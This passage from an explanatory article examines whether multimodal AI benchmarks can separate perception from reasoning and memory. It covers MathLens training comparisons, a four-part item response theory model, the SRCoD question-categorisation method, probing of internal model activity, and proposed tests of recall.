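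Rewards most consistently improved the reading of single facts, by 3 to 7 points in all six families. Their effect on solving problems from text ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 13. Chung and colleagues also found that rewards mostly helped on problems where the model had failed both parts, so perception and reasoning tended to improve together.

Imitating image solutions lowered all three scores in both families. The solutions may have been too easy to teach much reasoning. Those in Vision-R1's training set averaged about 820 tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 8,200 in a text-only mathematics set.

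Oddly, training on text solutions, which contain no pictures, improved the reading of single facts by 7 and 10 points. One question asks which of two angles measures 25 degrees. The starting model picked angle ZVY. After training on text solutions, Revisual-R1 detected that the diagram had no line from V to Z and correctly chose YVW. Chung and colleagues think that such training teaches models to recheck what they first saw. As evidence, they report that the trained models wrote "Wait" more often on questions they got right only after training than on questions they had always got right.

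The first group of questions is probably harder, though, and models may write "Wait" more on hard questions whether or not it helps. Either way, a model can partly reason its way to the answer, so even these short questions aren't a pure test of perception.

### Why selective change is stronger evidence than a correlation

Two separate abilities can correlate highly across models because developers improve both at once. Comparing one model before and after training removes much of this problem, since its size and basic design stay the same. If training greatly improves one score and barely changes another, the two scores can't be interchangeable measures of one ability.

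A larger gain on one test than on another doesn't quite establish two abilities, because an improvement in a single ability could raise one score by 20 points and the score on a harder test by 5. But if both scores depended on a single ability, any model that beat another on the text form would do at least as well as it on the image form. MathLens has clear exceptions. After training on text solutions, Open-Vision-Reasoner was about level with the finished Revisual-R1 on the text form (66% and 64%) but scored 7 points lower on the image form.

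GLM-4.1V 9B, from a different family, is a larger exception. Before its reasoning training, it solved 40% of the problems from text and 45% from images. Compared with Open-Vision-Reasoner after it had trained on text solutions, GLM-4.1V was 26 points behind on text and 6 points ahead on images. A single ability could not produce both differences, although the models may also differ in how familiar they are with geometry diagrams.

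Chung and colleagues warn that these public models differ in training data and settings as well as type of training, so the results can't show which type caused a change. This weakens the claim that training with rewards improves perception. It matters less for separability, because scores that change independently are separable regardless of the cause.

Solving a problem from an image evidently takes something that solving it from text does not. Perception is the obvious candidate, but familiarity with a style of drawing also plays a part. After imitating image solutions, Vision-R1 scored 34% on the original textbook diagrams, about the same as the starting model's 35%. Its loss showed only on newly drawn diagrams of the same problems, where it scored 27% against the starting model's 33%.

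Geometry may also be a special case, because few other subjects allow researchers to list every relevant fact. Chung and colleagues compiled another 107 problems on other subjects, with hand-checked descriptions. Training again mostly affected errors involving perception, but less reliably. Models trained on text solutions also made substantially fewer pure reasoning errors, so perception and reasoning could change separately on these problems too.

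### Item response theory

MathLens compares accuracies. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, instead estimates hidden quantities from a table of right and wrong answers. In its common form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1, 88% for a discrimination of 2, and 57% for a discrimination of 0.3. Software searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed answers most likely. Two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates, depending on which questions they answered.

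In March 2026, Uebayashi and colleagues extended this to questions with images. They split a model's ability into four parts, to match the four formats in which it saw each question (image, text, both, or just the answer options):

θ = base + I × image + T × text + I × T × cross-modal

I is 1 if the model gets the image and 0 if not, and T is defined the same way for the text. The cross-modal part counts only when the model gets both. Difficulty also has four parts, but the last three are subtracted because an image or a text makes the question easier. Discrimination also has four parts, which are all added.

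Take a made-up model with a base ability of 0.1, an image ability of 1, a text ability of 0.5 and a cross-modal ability of 1.5. Its total ability is 0.6 with only the text and 3.1 with both. Suppose it faces two questions with a base difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1. In both, the image lowers the difficulty by 0.2. In question A, the text lowers it by 0.3 and the combination by a further 1.5. In question B, the text alone lowers it by 2.5 and the combination adds nothing. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

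| | Options only | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A (needs both) | 5% | 15% | 11% | 89% |
| Question B (the text nearly suffices) | 5% | 15% | 52% | 94% |

The two questions look almost equally easy when the model has the image. Only the test without the image shows that the model can often answer question B from the text alone.

### Questions that need no image

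Uebayashi and colleagues applied the method to 900 questions from MMMU and 1,000 each from MathVista and SEED-Bench, using models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found many questions like B. One MMMU question refers to a figure and asks which lines give an impression of calm, as in the ocean and open prairies. A model can answer "horizontal" without seeing the figure.

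They also gave 200 questions from each benchmark to online workers, in three formats:

| | Image and text | Average of image only and text only |
|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 62% | 31% |
| MMMU | 41% | 27% |
| MathVista | 23% | 34% |

People clearly needed both the image and the text to answer SEED-Bench questions. Their MathVista results make little sense, since seeing both shouldn't lower accuracy. The results probably reflect careless answers or questions that the workers found too hard.

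The method's estimates of how much a question requires combining image and text correlated only weakly with how much combining them helped people. The correlation was 0.35 for SEED-Bench, about 0.08 for MMMU and about −0.15 for MathVista. Uebayashi and colleagues conclude that models and people answer in different ways. For MMMU and MathVista, an equally good explanation is that the workers couldn't do the questions.

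### Are the four parts discovered or built in?

The formula assigns every model an image ability, a text ability and a cross-modal ability, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to them. Because the formula has four parts and there are only four accuracies to explain, one for each format, it can fit almost any set of results.

Even the sign of the cross-modal part can depend on the scale. Suppose a model scores 10% with the options alone, 30% with the image, 50% with the text and 75% with both. In percentage points, the image adds 20 and the text adds 40, which predicts a score of 70% with both, so the cross-modal part is 5 points. Item response theory uses log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and on that scale the cross-modal part is −0.25. The formula doesn't allow negative parts, so the model would seem to have no cross-modal ability.

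The levels are partly arbitrary as well. If we raise every model's cross-modal ability by one and reduce the help every question gets from combining image and text by one, the predictions stay the same. Uebayashi and colleagues fix the levels by keeping each part between zero and an upper limit, and many of their estimates are exactly at one of these limits. On SEED-Bench, for example, the published cross-modal ability is 0.00 for 13 of 21 models.

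Different benchmarks give different estimates of a model's cross-modal ability, although the estimates should be similar if that ability were a stable property of the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the method gives a text ability of 4.0 and no cross-modal ability on MMMU, but no text ability and a cross-modal ability of 2.0 on SEED-Bench. Uebayashi and colleagues take the MMMU result to mean that the model relies heavily on text. Across all 24 models, the published cross-modal abilities on MMMU and MathVista correlate at only about 0.1, while the total abilities correlate at about 0.5.

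Uebayashi and colleagues also hid some answers and predicted them from the rest. Ordinary item response theory did about as well as the four-part versions. If the four parts described something real that a single ability misses, one would expect the four-part versions to predict better.

The method is more convincing as a way to find bad questions, although one result complicates this. On a fourth benchmark, about whether people's answers refer to the same part of a picture, it chose fewer faulty questions than simpler methods did but reproduced the full ranking of models less well. Uebayashi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's own ranking was unreliable because so many of its questions were poor. They may be right, but that would make reproducing the original rankings on the other three benchmarks weaker evidence that the method works.

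None of the four parts is the same as perception or reasoning. A model that gets a picture and four options but no question has to guess what the question was, which takes more than good vision. A model that gets only the text may answer from stored knowledge. MathLens avoids both problems by replacing the picture with a description instead of removing it.

### Adding the content of the questions

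A question can seem to need both image and text just because the tested models are bad at reading a certain kind of chart. In October 2026, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, tried to correct for this with information about the questions themselves. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2025 redundancy study.)

The SRCoD method first estimates how much of the information about a question's correct answer is available from either the image or the text, only from the image, only from the text, or only from the two together. It then uses these estimates as the starting point for an item response model of 14 AI models' answers in the same four formats. More confident starting estimates count for more, but the models' answers can override them.

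To check the results, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues collected human labels for 1,000 questions from each of MMMU, SEED-Bench and ScienceQA (a set of school science questions). They kept only the questions that most people could answer when shown both the text and the image. Five people then tried each remaining question without the text, and five tried it without the image.

SRCoD chose the same category as the human label for 61% of the questions. Multimodal item response theory matched the label for 56%, the starting estimates alone for 35%, and random choice for 25%. Guessing the most common category would probably do better than random choice. On ScienceQA, for instance, the starting estimates matched 46% of the labels but did badly across the four categories as a whole, which suggests they put most questions into one large category.

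The human labels are uncertain too. Annotators agreed only moderately (0.56 without the text and 0.63 without the image). The labels also depend on what the annotators knew. For example, anyone who remembers the Krebs cycle can answer an MMMU question about which pathway produces oxaloacetate without looking at the picture.

The categories predicted the behaviour of models that the method hadn't used, which is better evidence for them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues refitted SRCoD without any Qwen models, tested it on those models, and then did the same with the Ministral family. On questions that SRCoD classed as needing both image and text, the left-out models scored 11 to 23 points higher with both than with the better of the two alone. The other categories also predicted how these models would behave, so the categories seem to describe the questions and not just the models used to find them.

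A model could guess the answers to these example questions without seeing the image. One question is about the colour of a sidewalk, and "gray" is a good guess. Another is about which object has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building, of which only the horse is likely.

But a question that needs both the image and the text doesn't necessarily test reasoning. One of SRCoD's examples of such a question is about the colour of the chair next to a blue couch. The text is needed only to identify the chair, and the rest is perception. Removing every question that can be answered without the image could therefore still leave a benchmark with reasoning labels on questions that need hardly any reasoning.

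### Do the labels leave traces inside models?

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity while it reads a question. If knowledge and reasoning were separate abilities, tasks labelled "knowledge" might produce recognisably different activity from tasks labelled "reasoning". Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tested this, mainly on text, in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (October 2026).

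Researchers took 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and labelled half as knowledge (such as anatomy and world history) and half as reasoning (such as formal logic and college mathematics). They then trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the activity of five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. On subjects it had not seen in training, the classifier scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing scores about 0.5.

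Testing on new subjects made a large difference. When the researchers divided the subjects alphabetically, a split that should mean nothing, a classifier for one of the models scored 0.80 on questions from subjects it had trained on, because it had learned to recognise the subjects. On new subjects it scored 0.57.

The classifier might still have been picking up the vocabulary of the questions, since mathematics questions resemble one another. A similar classifier that used only the text of the questions scored 0.755. In a matched comparison, classifiers using the models' activity scored only 0.02 to 0.07 higher than those using the text, a difference that could easily be chance. The part of the network where the two labels differed most also changed with the choice of tasks, and no model had it in the same place in all three sets.

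The test was not sensitive enough for these results to show that knowledge and reasoning use the same mechanisms. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad added artificial differences to one model's activity to test whether a version of their method that corrects for vocabulary could detect them. It missed a difference of two standard deviations in all ten attempts and detected one of four standard deviations in only half. The method could therefore have missed a real difference of moderate size.

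A smaller analysis covered three multimodal models and ten tasks. The knowledge group included MMMU and questions about science diagrams. The group the researchers call capability-oriented included MME and several tests of reading text in images. It is therefore closer to perception than to reasoning. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.90, but prompt wording alone gave about 0.80. After the researchers adjusted for prompt length, answer format and whether a task had an image, the score fell to 0.21 to 0.54, no better than guessing.

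The researchers acknowledge that the two groups are not matched. Every task in the capability group has images, while two of the five knowledge tasks are text only, so a classifier could do well just by detecting whether a task has an image. A fairer comparison would use the same images for both groups and change only the question.

Even a stable difference in activity would not show that a model uses it to answer. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and measure which tasks the model then does worse on. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad cite one such study, in which knowledge retrieval depended more on a model's early layers and reasoning more on its later ones. This result is closer to the training evidence in MathLens because it shows a selective effect within one model, but the study used text tasks and did not test perception.

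### Extending the method to memory

These designs can separate perception from reasoning fairly well because a description can replace a picture, but they hardly test memory separately. In MathLens, solving from text requires knowing that an angle at the edge of a circle is half the arc it faces, so the "reasoning" score includes recall of geometry. A fourth form of each problem could also state the theorem. If a model solved the problem only when given the theorem, its earlier failure would be one of recall rather than reasoning.

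The same approach would work for the landmark questions that some benchmarks label as memory. A researcher could show a photograph of a building and ask which city it is in, then ask again with the building's name instead of the photograph. If the model answers only the second question correctly, it has learned the building's location but did not identify the building from the photograph. To check whether perception was the problem, the researcher could ask it to pick out another photograph of the same building, taken from a different side.

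Holding information in mind is harder to test this way, because a model can normally reread everything in its context. VisFactor's picture-number experiment changed only the pictures, whereas a memory version would keep the pictures the same and change whether the model can look back at them. The researcher could remove the pictures before asking about them, but the model would then have to rely only on its own written notes, so the test would partly measure how well it takes notes.
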